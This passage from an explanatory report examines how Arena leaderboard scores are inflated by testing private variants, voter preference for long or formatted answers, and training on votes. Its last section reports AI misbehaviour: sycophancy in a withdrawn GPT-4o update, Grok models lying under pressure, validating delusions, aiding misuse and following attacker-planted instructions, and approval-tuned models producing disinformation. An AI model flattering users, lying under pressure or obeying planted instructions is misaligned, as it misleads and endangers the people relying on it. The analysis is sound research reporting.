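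The paper also gives two different results from the simulation. In the main text, testing 10 variants raised the best score by about 100 points, but in an appendix, testing 20 variants raised it by 50. These can't both be right, because testing more variants can't lower the expected maximum. The first result implies that the true scores had a standard deviation (typical distance from the average) of about 65 points, and the second implies about 27. Arena's technical note attributes a third combination to the paper, 100 points for 20 variants.

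Singh and colleagues maintained their argument. In the appendix, they calculated the gain for identical copies separately but called that case less realistic than one with differing variants. They presented the live tests again at the NeurIPS conference in 2025, along with a simulation of two competing developers. The text of their slides doesn't include the 100-point or 50-point figure.

The two Aya-Vision-32B variants scored 38 points apart, a typical gap if variants' scores have a standard deviation of about 34, including the noise in the votes, but this is only one pair. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) gives three estimates of the gain from picking the best of 27 variants on Arena: 56, 45 and 32 points. Dividing these by κ gives standard deviations of 28, 22 and 16. The estimates come from repeatedly resampling 4,676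 matches in total, while the median model on the live leaderboard had 3,464 votes of its own at launch. Chance therefore probably accounts for more of the spread in that sample than it would on Arena.

A true standard deviation of 20 points is a reasonable working assumption, though not a measurement. With a standard deviation of 65, two randomly chosen variants would typically differ by more than 70 points, nearly twice the gap between Cohere's two finalists.

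When the variants differ, some of the winner's lead is real and some is luck. If σ is the standard deviation of the true scores and s is the standard error from the votes, the two parts are

real gain = κσ² / √(σ² + s²)

luck = κs² / √(σ² + s²)

For 27 variants with σ = 20 and 3,000 votes each, the winner's measured lead over the average variant is 42 points, of which 38 are real and 4 are luck. As votes accumulate, the measurement error s approaches zero and the luck disappears. The developer would then pick the truly best variant, which is 40 points above the average.

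| Variants tested | Luck if all are identical | Real gain if they differ (σ = 20) | Luck if they differ (σ = 20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 11 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 29 | 3 |
| 27 | 13 | 38 | 4 |
| 50 | 14 | 43 | 4 |

*Average gain in Arena points, with 3,000 votes for each variant.*

Real differences between variants reduce the part of the gain that comes from luck, because the variant with the highest score is then more likely to be the best one. They also make the total gain much larger. The paper's appendix gives a gain of 56 points for the best of 50 variants under the same assumptions, but it uses the same approximation as before, which overestimates the gain. The exact figure is 47 points, of which 43 come from real differences.

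The appendix calls this entire gain a bias that does not vanish. Whether it is a bias depends on what the score is meant to measure. The winner's score is 47 points too high as an estimate of the developer's typical variant, but only 4 points too high as an estimate of the winning variant itself, and more votes will correct that 4-point error. Singh and colleagues were largely answering a different question from Arena.

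The formulas don't account for a developer studying the votes from one round and training the next variants to win more of them, because they treat variants as independent draws from a fixed range. With such training, the average score rises from round to round, and nothing in the formulas limits how far. Maverick's experimental version ranked 30 places above the released one, which suggests how much deliberate tuning can achieve.

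### Is finding the best variant a benchmark's job?

*Feedback on Figure 7* accepts that the best variant may really be better and objects to calling this a problem, because "helping select the best model is part of a benchmark's job!" For someone choosing a chatbot, this is a good argument. If a developer tests 27 variants and releases the winner, the customer gets a model that voters really prefer to the average candidate, and the 26 worse variants do the customer no harm.

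The argument fails if the developer releases a different variant, because customers then don't benefit from the selection. In its first reply to the paper, which Willison quotes, Arena said it publishes a score only "for the model they release publicly." But earlier that month, Arena had listed Maverick's experimental version in second place.

Even if a developer releases its best-scoring variant, the score can give a false impression of how developers compare. In the two-developer simulation, the first developer's models are weaker on average, but it ranks higher because it tests several and submits the best, while the second submits only one. A customer choosing between the two released models can trust the ranking, but an investor would be wrong to take it as evidence that the first developer has the better research team. Customers may also miss out on a better model, since the second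 developer might have had a stronger variant that it never tested.

Voters' preferences are also only one measure of quality. Willison noted that bulleted lists and answers of a particular length tend to do well on Arena, so selecting variants by their Arena scores may favour those that produce such answers.

Willison was disappointed that Arena's replies did not address the central complaint, that a developer could test dozens of models and publish only the best score. He wanted a footnote beside each top model giving the number of variants tested and the scores of the unreleased ones. Those numbers would settle most of the argument about how much private testing raises a score, because the spread of the scores would give an estimate of σ, and the formulas above would then separate the real gain from the luck. Arena publishes scores only for released models, so outsiders have had to guess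 at σ.

### Unequal access to tests and votes

Best-of-N selection distorts comparisons less if every developer does it to the same extent. Singh and colleagues found no private models from academic laboratories in their sample, and argued that only some developers knew they could test several at once. Arena replied that it had published its rules for unreleased models on 1 March 2024, and that any developer could submit as many variants as it liked, subject to capacity. It said larger companies submit more because they develop more. Both accounts can be true, but an open rule still favours a company that can afford to train 27 candidates.

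Votes were also unevenly divided among companies. By the paper's estimate, OpenAI had received 20.4% of all Arena data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models together had received 29.7%. On their busiest days, one OpenAI model and one Google model each appeared in 34% of the battles the researchers sampled. The highest figure for Reka, a small start-up, was 3.3%. These peaks are imprecise because they come from days with only 100 to 152 sampled battles. Arena said it deliberately shows the best models more often, whoever made them, to give visitors a better experience.

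Extra votes make a model's score more precise and help a developer pick the right variant. They also give the developer more prompts from real users, which it can use in training. Each private variant takes battles away from public models, because Arena shows new entries more often. The researchers calculated that 205 of the 243 public models had almost stopped appearing by the spring of 2025, although Arena listed only 47 as retired. Arena promised to mark retired models clearly.

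### Selection on fixed benchmarks

The same luck affects scores on fixed benchmarks, where it does not fade over time, because a model that happens to suit the 500 questions on a test will suit them just as well next year.

Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, examined how much picking the highest scorer inflates the leading score on 14 benchmarks. They repeatedly drew random samples of each benchmark's questions, ranked the models on each sample, and measured how far the winner's score on the sample exceeded its score on the full test. After scaling this excess to the full number of questions, they estimated that the leading scores were between 0.09 and 3.86 percentage points too high.

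On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks, two of the 173 entries tied for first place with 79.2%. The correction for luck lowered both scores to 78.3%. Although this change is small, seven of the 13 increases in the benchmark's top score during 2025 were smaller than the estimated effect of luck. Xu and colleagues identified a leading group of 13 models that the test could not reliably rank against one another.

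To test the correction, they picked the leaders using half of each benchmark's questions and rescored them on the other half. The leaders' scores were off by 2.38 points on average without the correction and by 0.73 with it. The correction accounts for selection among the models on the public table, but it can't account for variants that a developer tested privately and never submitted, because the calculation needs those variants' answers.

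Outsiders don't know how many variants a developer tried, so Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, calculated how many it could have tried before its published lead stopped being convincing. That number depends on how similar the variants are. On a fixed test, variants of one model tend to get the same questions right, so their scores differ less by chance and picking the best of them gains less. In the scenarios they examined, 27 related variants required the same correction as 5 to 19 independent ones. Related variants on Arena are probably closer to independent, because each one faces different prompts and voters.

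Variants' overall scores can be much less similar than their answers suggest. In a family of five variants of Qwen2.5, a small open-weight model, the correlation between two variants' answers was 0.90 across all the questions in two benchmarks, but the correlation between their overall scores was only 0.46. This is because the overall score weighted both benchmarks equally, and the variants agreed much less on the smaller one, which had 1,319 questions against 14,042 and contributed 91% of the random variation in the score.

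Yang and Chen then examined 394 pairs of neighbouring models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public table of benchmark scores. In 391 pairs, the higher-ranked model's lead was too small to be convincing even if its developer had tested only one variant. Of the other three leads, the third-placed model's would stop being convincing if its developer had secretly tested three or more variants. The first-placed model's lead would remain convincing only if the hidden variants were very similar, with a correlation of at least 0.85.

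## How much of a winning score is style, and can it be separated out?

Arena's voters tend to prefer long answers. *Does style matter?* (LMSYS, August 2024) estimates that an answer longer than its rival by a typical margin gains the equivalent of 43 Arena points. Under the assumptions used above, a developer would gain about as much by finding the truly best of 27 variants. Formatting and a cheerful tone also win votes on Arena, but far fewer. Arena now removes the estimated effect of length and formatting from its ratings by default. This adjustment, called style control, moves some models by many places. But when Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent tried similar adjustments on French votes in *What Wins a Vote?* (2026), the adjusted rankings agreed no better with independent measures of ability than the unadjusted ranking did.

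### Training a model to win votes

Developers can use the records of Arena battles for preference optimisation, a kind of post-training that adjusts a model's weights to make the winning answer in each pair more likely and the losing answer less likely. Over many pairs, the model shifts towards the traits that winning answers share, so it becomes more accurate if they are more often correct than the losing answers, and wordier if they are more often long. Developers can also use the data indirectly, for example to decide which kinds of training material to add.

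*The Leaderboard Illusion* includes an experiment on how much training on Arena data can help. The researchers gave the same amount of further training to three copies of a small Cohere model with 7 billion weights. Samples from Arena battles made up none of the training data for the first copy, 30% for the second and 70% for the third. The rest came from Cohere's own collection of instructions, mathematics, code and multilingual tasks. The researchers then tested the copies on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from Arena, with GPT-4o judging each copy's answers against those of Llama 3.1 8B.

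| Share of Arena data in training | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, and most of the gain came from the first 30%. Scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, fell slightly. *The Leaderboard Illusion* concludes that the gains were highly specific to Arena's kind of question. However, a multiple-choice test can't show whether the model's chat answers had become more useful or only more pleasing.

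The experiment also does not separate style from subject matter. Arena's visitors ask many puzzle and coding questions. In a sample of Arena traffic that Cohere received, 7.3% of the prompts from December 2024 appeared again word for word in January 2025. Training on Arena data gives a model practice at these questions as well as at the style voters like.

LMArena objected that the experiment is weak evidence about Arena, because ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 items judged by a model, with no human votes. The researchers had partly anticipated this by citing a 98.6% correlation between ArenaHard's rankings and those of Arena's voters. But that figure describes models in general and may not hold for a model trained on Arena data, particularly if the judge, GPT-4o, scores some habits higher than people do. The experiment is good evidence that Arena data helps on Arena's questions, but weaker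 evidence of how many human votes a model trained on that data would win.

In *RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), ten AI agents each trained a chat model from the same starting weights, and people at a conference and online voted on pairs of answers. Each agent then received the records of its own model's 213 to 276 comparisons and had three more days to improve the model. The researchers told the agents nothing about what the votes showed.

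In a second round of voting, eight of the ten models gained on an NVIDIA reference model in style-adjusted ratings. The median gain across all ten was 28 points, while their benchmark results barely changed. This fits the pattern in the Cohere experiment, but the gain is uncertain. The first round's ratings were based on roughly 150 votes per model, which gives a standard error of nearly 30 points, and any error in the reference model's rating would shift all ten gains together.

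Five of the ten agent-trained models wrote longer answers in the second round. The largest increase came from the model trained by DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, whose median answer grew from 61 tokens to 508. The median answer from the model trained by GPT-6 Astra fell from 519 tokens to 305, and that model stayed level with the reference.

### The style of the Llama 4 answers

Meta's experimental Maverick gave long, heavily formatted answers, which is what one would expect from tuning for votes. Surge AI, a company that sells data for training models, reports that when someone asked Maverick "what time is it?", it produced bulleted options, bold text and emojis without answering the question. A chatbot with no access to a clock could say in one sentence that it doesn't know the time.

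Surge AI, which has a commercial interest in showing that anonymous visitors are poor judges, also reviewed 500 Arena votes and disagreed with 52% of them. If every vote is a choice between two answers, two people choosing at random would disagree about half the time, so the figure would mean that Surge AI's reviewers agreed with Arena's voters about as often as chance would produce. That is a strong claim to base on one company's review of 500 votes.

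Length, lists and bold text are at least easy to count, so it is possible to estimate how many votes they win.

### How style control works

Style control adds measurements of style to the regression that produces Arena's ratings. In the ordinary regression, each vote is one row of data. The row has a column for every model, containing +1 for the model on the left, −1 for the model on the right and 0 for all the others. The outcome is 1 if the left-hand model won and 0 if it lost. Software then finds the strengths, written β, that make the recorded outcomes most probable, given that

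P(A beats B) = σ(β_A − β_B), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

This is the Bradley-Terry formula written with e, so one unit of β is worth about 174 Arena points.

LMSYS measured four features of every answer: its length in tokens and its numbers of headers, lists and bold phrases. The last three come from Markdown, a set of plain-text symbols that chat websites display as formatting. For each feature f, the regression gains a column containing

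z = (f_A − f_B) / (f_A + f_B)

Dividing by the sum makes the difference proportional to the size of the answers. A 520-token answer exceeds a 500-token answer by 20 tokens, and a 40-token answer exceeds a 20-token answer by the same amount, but z is 0.02 in the first case and 0.33 in the second. LMSYS then rescaled each column so that one unit equals one standard deviation across the battles. The full formula is

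P(A beats B) = σ(β_A − β_B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄)

The software estimates the model strengths, β, and the four style coefficients, γ, at the same time. Each γ is the change in A's log-odds of winning when A's answer exceeds B's by one standard deviation on that feature, with the same two models and no other difference in style. Each β now measures a model's strength against an opponent whose answers match its own in length and formatting.

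In August 2024, the coefficient for length was 0.249, which corresponds to odds of 1.28 to 1 (e^0.249). Between two equally strong models, the one with the longer answer would therefore win 56% of the votes (1.28/2.28), an advantage of 43 rating points (0.249 × 174).

| Feature | Coefficient, all four features included | Value in Arena points | Coefficient, length left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.249 | 43 | – |
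| Lists | 0.031 | 5 | 0.111 |
| Headers | 0.024 | 4 | 0.044 |
| Bold text | 0.019 | 3 | 0.056 |

*Each value is for an advantage of one standard deviation.*

The coefficients for formatting are small partly because longer answers tend to contain more formatting. When LMSYS left length out of the regression, the coefficient for lists more than tripled, probably because it then included some of the effect of length. *WorldPM* (2025), a study of models trained to predict human preferences, also found that length mattered more than Markdown.

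The style-controlled regression can separate the effect of length from a model's quality because even a wordy model sometimes gives the shorter answer. If the model does worse in those battles, the regression attributes part of its success to length. For example, if two models are equally good but one usually writes answers one standard deviation longer, the ordinary regression would rate the wordier model about 43 points higher, while style control would rate them equally.

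### Which models moved

LMSYS developed style control partly to answer users who wondered why GPT-4o mini ranked so high and Claude so low. The adjustment lowered GPT-4o mini's ranking and raised Claude's.

| Model | Ordinary rank | Length controlled | Formatting controlled | Both controlled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o-latest | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 5 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
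| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

Grok-2-mini fell twelve places, and Claude 3 Opus rose six. On hard prompts, Grok-2-mini fell from 5th to 13th and Claude 3 Opus rose from 14th to 7th. But changes in rank can exaggerate changes in score. Five of the models LMSYS listed tied for sixth in the ordinary ranking, and when scores are that close, a modest adjustment can move a model many places.

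ChatGPT-4o-latest came first in every version of the ranking, so style as measured here did not explain its lead.

### Tone and emoji

In April 2025, LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* extended the method to emoji and tone. Gemini 2.0 Flash, a Google model, sorted the chatbot's tone in each conversation into one of five classes, from very negative to very positive. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78%.

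Neutral answers lost to answers in every other tone except negative. Even very negative answers beat neutral ones 54% of the time. Arena suggests that this reflects requests such as "Roast me", where the user wants an insult.

These win rates overstate the effect of tone itself, since the cheerful answers may have been longer or have come from better models. The full regression controls for both, and its coefficients were 0.029 for a very positive tone, −0.043 for a negative tone and 0.238 for length. The coefficient for emoji was practically zero, at −0.004. If these estimates apply to the experimental Maverick, its emoticons did little to win votes, and the length of its answers did much more.

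In the ranking that adjusted for style, tone and emoji, the experimental Maverick and xAI's Grok-3 both dropped, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which has a more subdued style, rose. Style control alone had put the experimental Maverick fifth, with 1,307 points according to The Decoder. The gap between this and its ordinary score of 1,417 doesn't measure how many points came from style, because the adjustment also changes other models' scores.

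Fifth place is still far above the released version's 32nd, though the 32nd-place rank probably wasn't adjusted for length and formatting. Those features therefore seem to explain only part of the difference between the two versions. The experimental version may have given better answers, or it may have pleased voters in ways that the four features don't measure.

### What Arena changed later

Style control became the default view of Arena's leaderboard in May 2025, according to Huang and colleagues. That summer, LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* reported that the style coefficients had been fairly stable over time. LMArena released 140,000 conversations alongside it, with token and formatting counts for the answers, so outsiders can repeat the calculation.

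On 26 August 2025, Arena made an exception for its search leaderboard, where models search the web before answering. It had noticed that style affected votes differently there, so it went back to the ordinary regression while it studied the question. Answers based on search results contain citations, and a long answer may be long because it cites more evidence.

In May 2026, Arena added two more columns to its regression: one corrects for an answer's position on the screen, and the other for whether a model is related to the one that wrote the earlier chat. These corrections have a firmer basis than the one for length because Arena draws the two models in these battles at random. A model's quality doesn't affect which side of the screen it appears on, so any advantage for the left side can only be a bias. Length is different because it depends on the model, and an answer may be longer because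 it has more content.

### What other leaderboards found

Voters on other leaderboards also prefer longer answers. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown* (2025), which describes a rival to Arena, reports that an answer 2,000 tokens shorter than its competitor won 20% of the time, while one 2,000 tokens longer won 67%. In Huang and colleagues' first round of voting, the longer answer won 72% of the decisive votes. Its share rose from 57% when the answers were close in length to 81% when one was more than 6.7 times as long as the other.

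The leaderboards disagree much more about formatting. Huang and colleagues used Arena's formula on their own votes and got quite different coefficients. In their first round, lists (0.294) and bold text (0.223) mattered more than length (0.169). In the second round, about a week later, length had the largest coefficient (0.394) and bold text had no measurable effect. Both rounds were small, with 795 and 1,096 usable votes, so some of this variation is noise. Still, Arena's coefficients evidently can't be applied to another leaderboard without checking.

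Zilinskas and colleagues had far more data, with 137,293 French votes from Compar:IA, a voting site run by the French government, where Zilinskas works. They measured 13 features, including readability, sentence length and variety of vocabulary. With all 13 in the regression, a one-standard-deviation advantage in vocabulary variety was associated with 17% higher odds of winning, or 27 points. The same advantage was associated with 18 points for bold text and 14 for length. Vocabulary variety is not among the four features that LMSYS chose. The sizes aren't directly comparable with Arena's because they scaled the features differently.

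How much of a score is due to style depends on the measure used. In the first round held by Huang and colleagues, style control narrowed the gap between the best and worst of the ten models from 365 points to 208. The effect looks smaller when measured by individual votes. In the French data, adjusting for formatting changed which model the ratings favoured in only 5.3% of battles.

Ranks moved more, with the full adjustment shifting 36 of the 116 French-ranked models by at least ten places. On Compar:IA's live site in July 2026, turning on the site's own style control moved GPT-5.3 from 47th to 1st and Mistral Medium from 2nd to 28th.

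### Does the adjusted ranking measure ability better?

A ranking with GPT-5.3 first looks more believable than one with it in 47th place, just as Claude's rise did to users in 2024. But this only shows that the adjustment agrees with what people already thought. Zilinskas and colleagues looked for outside evidence by comparing their rankings with seven capability benchmarks. The broadest was the Epoch Capabilities Index, Epoch AI's combined measure of many tests, which covered 38 of the models.

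The ordinary French ranking correlated at 0.72 with that index. Adjusting for formatting lowered the correlation to 0.70, and adjusting for all the features lowered it to 0.64. The formatting adjustment lowered the correlation with each of the seven benchmarks, but every difference was within the margin of error. The comparison with the index left out GPT-5.3 and the version of Mistral Medium that had moved so far on the live site.

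Controlling for style didn't bring the rankings closer to the benchmarks, as it should have if style were simply a distraction from ability. This doesn't prove that style control makes a ranking worse, because benchmarks mostly contain hard questions with definite answers, and a model can be good at those without being good at everyday conversation.

One likely reason is that better models also write longer and better organised answers. In the French data, models that used more bold text, lists and headers tended to have higher ratings (a correlation of 0.60). The regression can't show whether the formatting won those votes or merely accompanied better content. LMSYS acknowledged this problem from the start, giving the example of a reasoning question, where an answer that explains each step is both longer and more likely to be right.

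An even clearer example is Scale AI's style control, which includes loading time because its users preferred answers that took longer to appear. Few people enjoy waiting, so the delay is probably a proxy for something else. Scale AI suggests that users take the wait as a sign of deeper thought, but admits that an unmeasured factor could be responsible. If slow models give better answers because they reason for longer, correcting for loading time penalises them for that reasoning. With that correction alone, the reasoning version of Claude Opus 4.1 fell from second place to seventh.

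An experiment that showed voters the same content in different formats could settle the matter. LMSYS said in 2024 that it hoped to run randomised trials of length and formatting, and Zilinskas and colleagues were still calling for such an experiment in 2026. Until then, they recommend publishing the ordinary and adjusted rankings side by side. That seems right for readers too, because layout may reasonably matter to people who read a chatbot's answers all day but probably not to those who feed the answers into another program.

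### What style control leaves in the score

Style control can also remove too little. Even after adjustment for length, the model that DeepSeek's agent trained was 207 points behind the reference in the first round and 35 behind in the second, when its answers were eight times as long. Much of the improvement was probably real, because its early answers were often too short to be useful, with a fifth of them under 150 characters. But the result shows that a model can still gain a great deal under style control while writing far more.

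Style is hard to separate out partly because a single coefficient has to cover every case. In the French data, extra length was associated with 45% higher odds of winning among short answers but only 6% among long ones. Arena's proportional measure partly accounts for this, because 20 extra tokens count for more in a short answer.

A developer could also tune a model for the adjusted score. The four features don't cover a warm tone, a varied vocabulary or flattery, so a model can still win votes with them. A developer could also tune the model's use of the four features themselves, because each coefficient is an average over many kinds of question. Zilinskas and colleagues estimated that one standard deviation more bold text was associated with 64% higher odds of winning on questions about politics and government, and 15% higher odds on questions about education. For translations, the estimate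 was slightly negative. These figures are rough, but they suggest that a model would gain more than the adjustment takes away if it used bold text only where voters like it. Training on votes could produce this behavior without anyone planning it.

Style control adjusts a system's score using only the answers that voters saw, so it cannot be used to check whether that system is the one the developer released. Even if it had removed every effect of style from the experimental Maverick's score, the score would still have belonged to a model that Meta had not released.

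## Does tuning a model to win comparisons make it less safe?

Tuning a model to win votes could raise three safety concerns. If the tuned variant is released, its users get the traits that won the votes, such as flattery. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI withdrew a flattering version of GPT-4o and partly blamed its own use of user ratings. Training for approval might also weaken a model's safeguards more broadly, including its honesty and its refusal to help with crimes. Experiments partly support this, but the effects are uneven and often small. If the tuned variant is never released, people may judge the released model's safety by the variant's behaviour.

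### How Arena's voters treat refusals

Models lose votes when they refuse requests. *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction* (Pasch, 2025) examined 49,938 Arena battles in which the voter sent a single prompt. Pasch labelled 3,500 answers by hand and used them to train a classifier, which was right 88% of the time on answers held back from training. The classifier separates ethical refusals, such as declining to explain how to hack a computer, from technical ones, such as having no access to the current gold price. It also identifies disclaimers, where the model expresses a reservation but still attempts the task.

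| Kind of answer | Share of answers | Won | Lost | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 87.2% | 36% | 33% | 31% |
| Ethical disclaimer | 1.2% | 38% | 34% | 28% |
| Technical disclaimer | 5.7% | 30% | 39% | 31% |
| Technical refusal | 3.2% | 16% | 46% | 39% |
| Ethical refusal | 2.7% | 8% | 51% | 41% |

An ethical refusal won only 4% of the time against a normal answer. The penalty remained after Pasch adjusted for which models were competing, answer length and how closely each answer matched the prompt.

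If a tie counts as half a win, a normal answer earned 0.52 of a win on average and an ethical refusal earned 0.29. By a rough calculation, a model that refused 2.7% of prompts would therefore gain about 4 Arena points by answering everything, or about 6 using Pasch's adjusted figures. A model that refused 10% of prompts would gain 16 to 24 points. Most models would gain far more from writing longer answers, but a few points can decide first place.

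Most of the refused prompts didn't look dangerous, so these votes don't show that people want dangerous help. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged only 30% of the refused prompts. The rest included light-hearted jokes and questions about cheating in video games, and voters may reasonably have punished a model for refusing those. Refusals did somewhat better when the tool had flagged the prompt, winning 11% of the time against 7% otherwise. When the request concerned illegal activity, refusals won 15% of the time and lost 34% of the time.

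Voters penalize needless refusals most, but even refusals to help with something illegal lose more than twice as often as they win. A model trained only on these votes would learn to refuse less in both cases.

Better wording can recover some of the votes. Pasch found that ethical refusals did better when they were longer or addressed the user's actual request. *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026) reports an experiment in which adding explanations raised users' average satisfaction with occasional refusals from 1.23 to 1.91. But participants were still more satisfied with hallucinations (answers the model made up) than with refusals. Training on ratings like these could teach a model to invent an answer when it doesn't have one.

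Ratings are also a poor guide to when a model should refuse. In the user study *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), the way the model responded accounted for about 22% of the variation in how ethically appropriate people found its behaviour, compared with 0.04% for the user's intent.

Arena may exaggerate the penalty, since its voters see the refusal beside another model's answer. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, looked for a similar effect in ordinary conversations with 15 models. Because chatbots choose their words partly at random, the same model sometimes refuses a prompt and sometimes answers a nearly identical one. Kireyev compared how often users sent another message in the two cases. Of the 13 sets of conversations with enough data, seven showed a drop of 3 to 17 percentage points after a refusal, and six showed no clear effect. The largest drop was for the original GPT-4. The comparison is valid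 only if no hidden difference between the prompts affects both whether the model refuses and whether the user continues, which is plausible but hard to verify.

Commercial pressure also exists outside Arena, though not for every model. Kireyev and Vitorino (2025), in *User preferences for large language model refusals*, estimated from Arena data that strict refusals by proprietary models let weaker open models compete for users with risky prompts.

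### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) provides the best evidence that traits that win votes can reach the public. Sycophancy means telling users what they want to hear at the expense of the truth or the users' interests.

OpenAI updates the models in ChatGPT through further post-training. In one stage, reinforcement learning, the model writes answers, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The signals reflect qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. For the April 2025 update to GPT-4o, OpenAI added a signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. The update also included changes involving memory and newer data.

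Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believes the thumbs-up and thumbs-down data probably made the problem worse, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

The update then did well in OpenAI's standard tests and in an A/B test, in which a small number of users tried the new version and OpenAI looked at their ratings and usage. Some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off, but they had not been asked to look for sycophancy, and OpenAI's release process had no specific test for it. The safety tests that could block a release mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. OpenAI weighed its testers' unease against the users' approval and released the model.

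The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see a problem with the model's behaviour. Besides flattering people, it validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI acknowledged that this could endanger users' mental health or encourage risky behaviour. It changed the system prompt on Sunday night to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

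OpenAI wrote in its first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time. OpenAI later promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to let problems with a model's behaviour block a launch even when user tests looked good. It also planned to try some updates on volunteers first.

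OpenAI's explanation is credible partly because it embarrasses the company. But OpenAI called it an early assessment, and since several changes went into the same update, nobody outside the company can tell how much of the sycophancy came from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down data. OpenAI also published no figures for how much sycophancy had increased.

The episode also shows a limit of any rule requiring the evaluated and shipped models to match. Users in OpenAI's A/B test tried the update itself and liked it, but the test still failed because it measured approval rather than what OpenAI needed to know.

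### Grok 4.1

xAI released Grok 4.1 in November 2025, and this time the safety figures came with the launch. xAI announced that the version that reasons before answering led Arena's text ranking with 1,483 points, 31 more than the best model from any other company. The version that answers directly came second with 1,465. Their predecessor, Grok 4, had ranked 33rd. The lead was brief, because Google's Gemini 3 arrived a few hours later with 1,501 points, as VentureBeat reported.

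xAI had tuned the model for qualities that have no single right answer. In a passage quoted by OODA Loop, it said it had used reinforcement learning to "optimize the style, personality, helpfulness, and alignment of the model", with other AI models as judges. Grok 4.1 is therefore better evidence about tuning for style and personality than about training directly on human votes.

xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025), its published report on the model's safety tests, shows a sharp rise in sycophancy. In the test, a user asks a question and suggests a wrong answer. For example, the user asks for the fourth element in sodium bicarbonate and guesses nitrogen. Grok 4 gave in 7% of the time. The rate for Grok 4.1 was 19% with reasoning and 23% without.

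xAI measured dishonesty with MASK, a set of 1,000 questions that put a model under pressure to contradict what it says it believes when there is no pressure. The rate rose from 43% to 49% with reasoning and 46% without. With 1,000 questions, chance alone could easily produce a three-point rise, but probably not a six-point one.

The card also says that xAI trained Grok 4.1 to be more honest and less sycophantic, and that the training worked. That could be true even though both rates rose, if the rest of the tuning raised them by more than this training lowered them. The Decoder's *Grok 4.1 tops emotional intelligence scores yet drifts into sycophancy* suggests that the push for emotional intelligence made the model more eager to please. This is a reasonable guess, but comparing the two finished models can't confirm it, because xAI may have changed many other things between them.

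Later figures make Grok 4.1 look worse on misuse as well. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (April 2026) reported an automated audit of three generations of Grok, in which an AI system built scenarios to draw out bad behaviour. The table combines results from the two cards.

| Behaviour | Grok 4 | Grok 4.1 | Grok 4.20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopts a user's wrong suggestion | 7% | 19% / 23% | 4% |
| Lies under pressure (MASK) | 43% | 49% / 46% | 27% |
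| Validates a user's delusions (audit) | 4% | 8% | 2% |
| Cooperates with misuse in chat (audit) | 19% | 33% | 14% |
| Cooperates when the system prompt encourages misuse (audit) | 16% | 20% | 32% |
| Carries out harmful tasks as an agent (AgentHarm) | – | 14% / 4% | 30% |
| Falls for instructions planted by an attacker (AgentDojo) | – | 5% / 1% | 33% |

*Where Grok 4.1 has two figures, the first is with reasoning and the second without. The Grok 4.20 figures are for its single-agent mode, and its MASK test was a modified version.*

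Grok 4.1 did worst of the three on flattery, honesty and misuse in chat. Grok 4.20 improved on all of these, which xAI links partly to training against sycophancy. But Grok 4.20 did much worse than Grok 4.1 on the two agent tests, and it was more willing to follow a system prompt that encouraged misuse. xAI describes this greater willingness as a side effect of getting better at following instructions.

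The choice of test matters too. xAI also measured how much its models' answers changed when it altered only the user's stated opinion. By that measure, Grok 4.20 was about as sycophantic as Grok 4, with rates of 35% and 36%.

### Does training for approval weaken safeguards in general?

Product updates change too many things at once to show whether tuning a model to win comparisons makes it less safe, so controlled experiments are more useful. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B, to win over simulated audiences. The models wrote sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts about news stories. For each product, candidate or story, a model wrote competing messages, and 20 audience members, all played by GPT-4o mini, chose between them.

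El and Zou tried two training methods. One taught the model to produce messages like the winning ones, and the other also taught it to predict what the audience would say about each message. They then used GPT-4o to check messages about new products, candidates and stories for harmful content.

| Harmful content | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales pitches | 0.9% | 1.4% / 1.3% | 2.3% | 2.4% / 2.6% |
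| Disinformation in campaign statements | 5.7% | 7.0% / 7.2% | 5.1% | 6.4% / 6.4% |
| Populist rhetoric in campaign statements | 26.7% | 30.0% / 29.9% | 23.0% | 24.5% / 25.0% |
| Disinformation in social media posts | 1.7% | 4.0% / 4.8% | 7.8% | 6.6% / 5.5% |
| Encouragement of harmful behaviour in posts | 1.6% | 1.7% / 1.9% | 1.0% | 1.2% / 1.4% |

*The two figures after training are for the two methods, in the order described above.*

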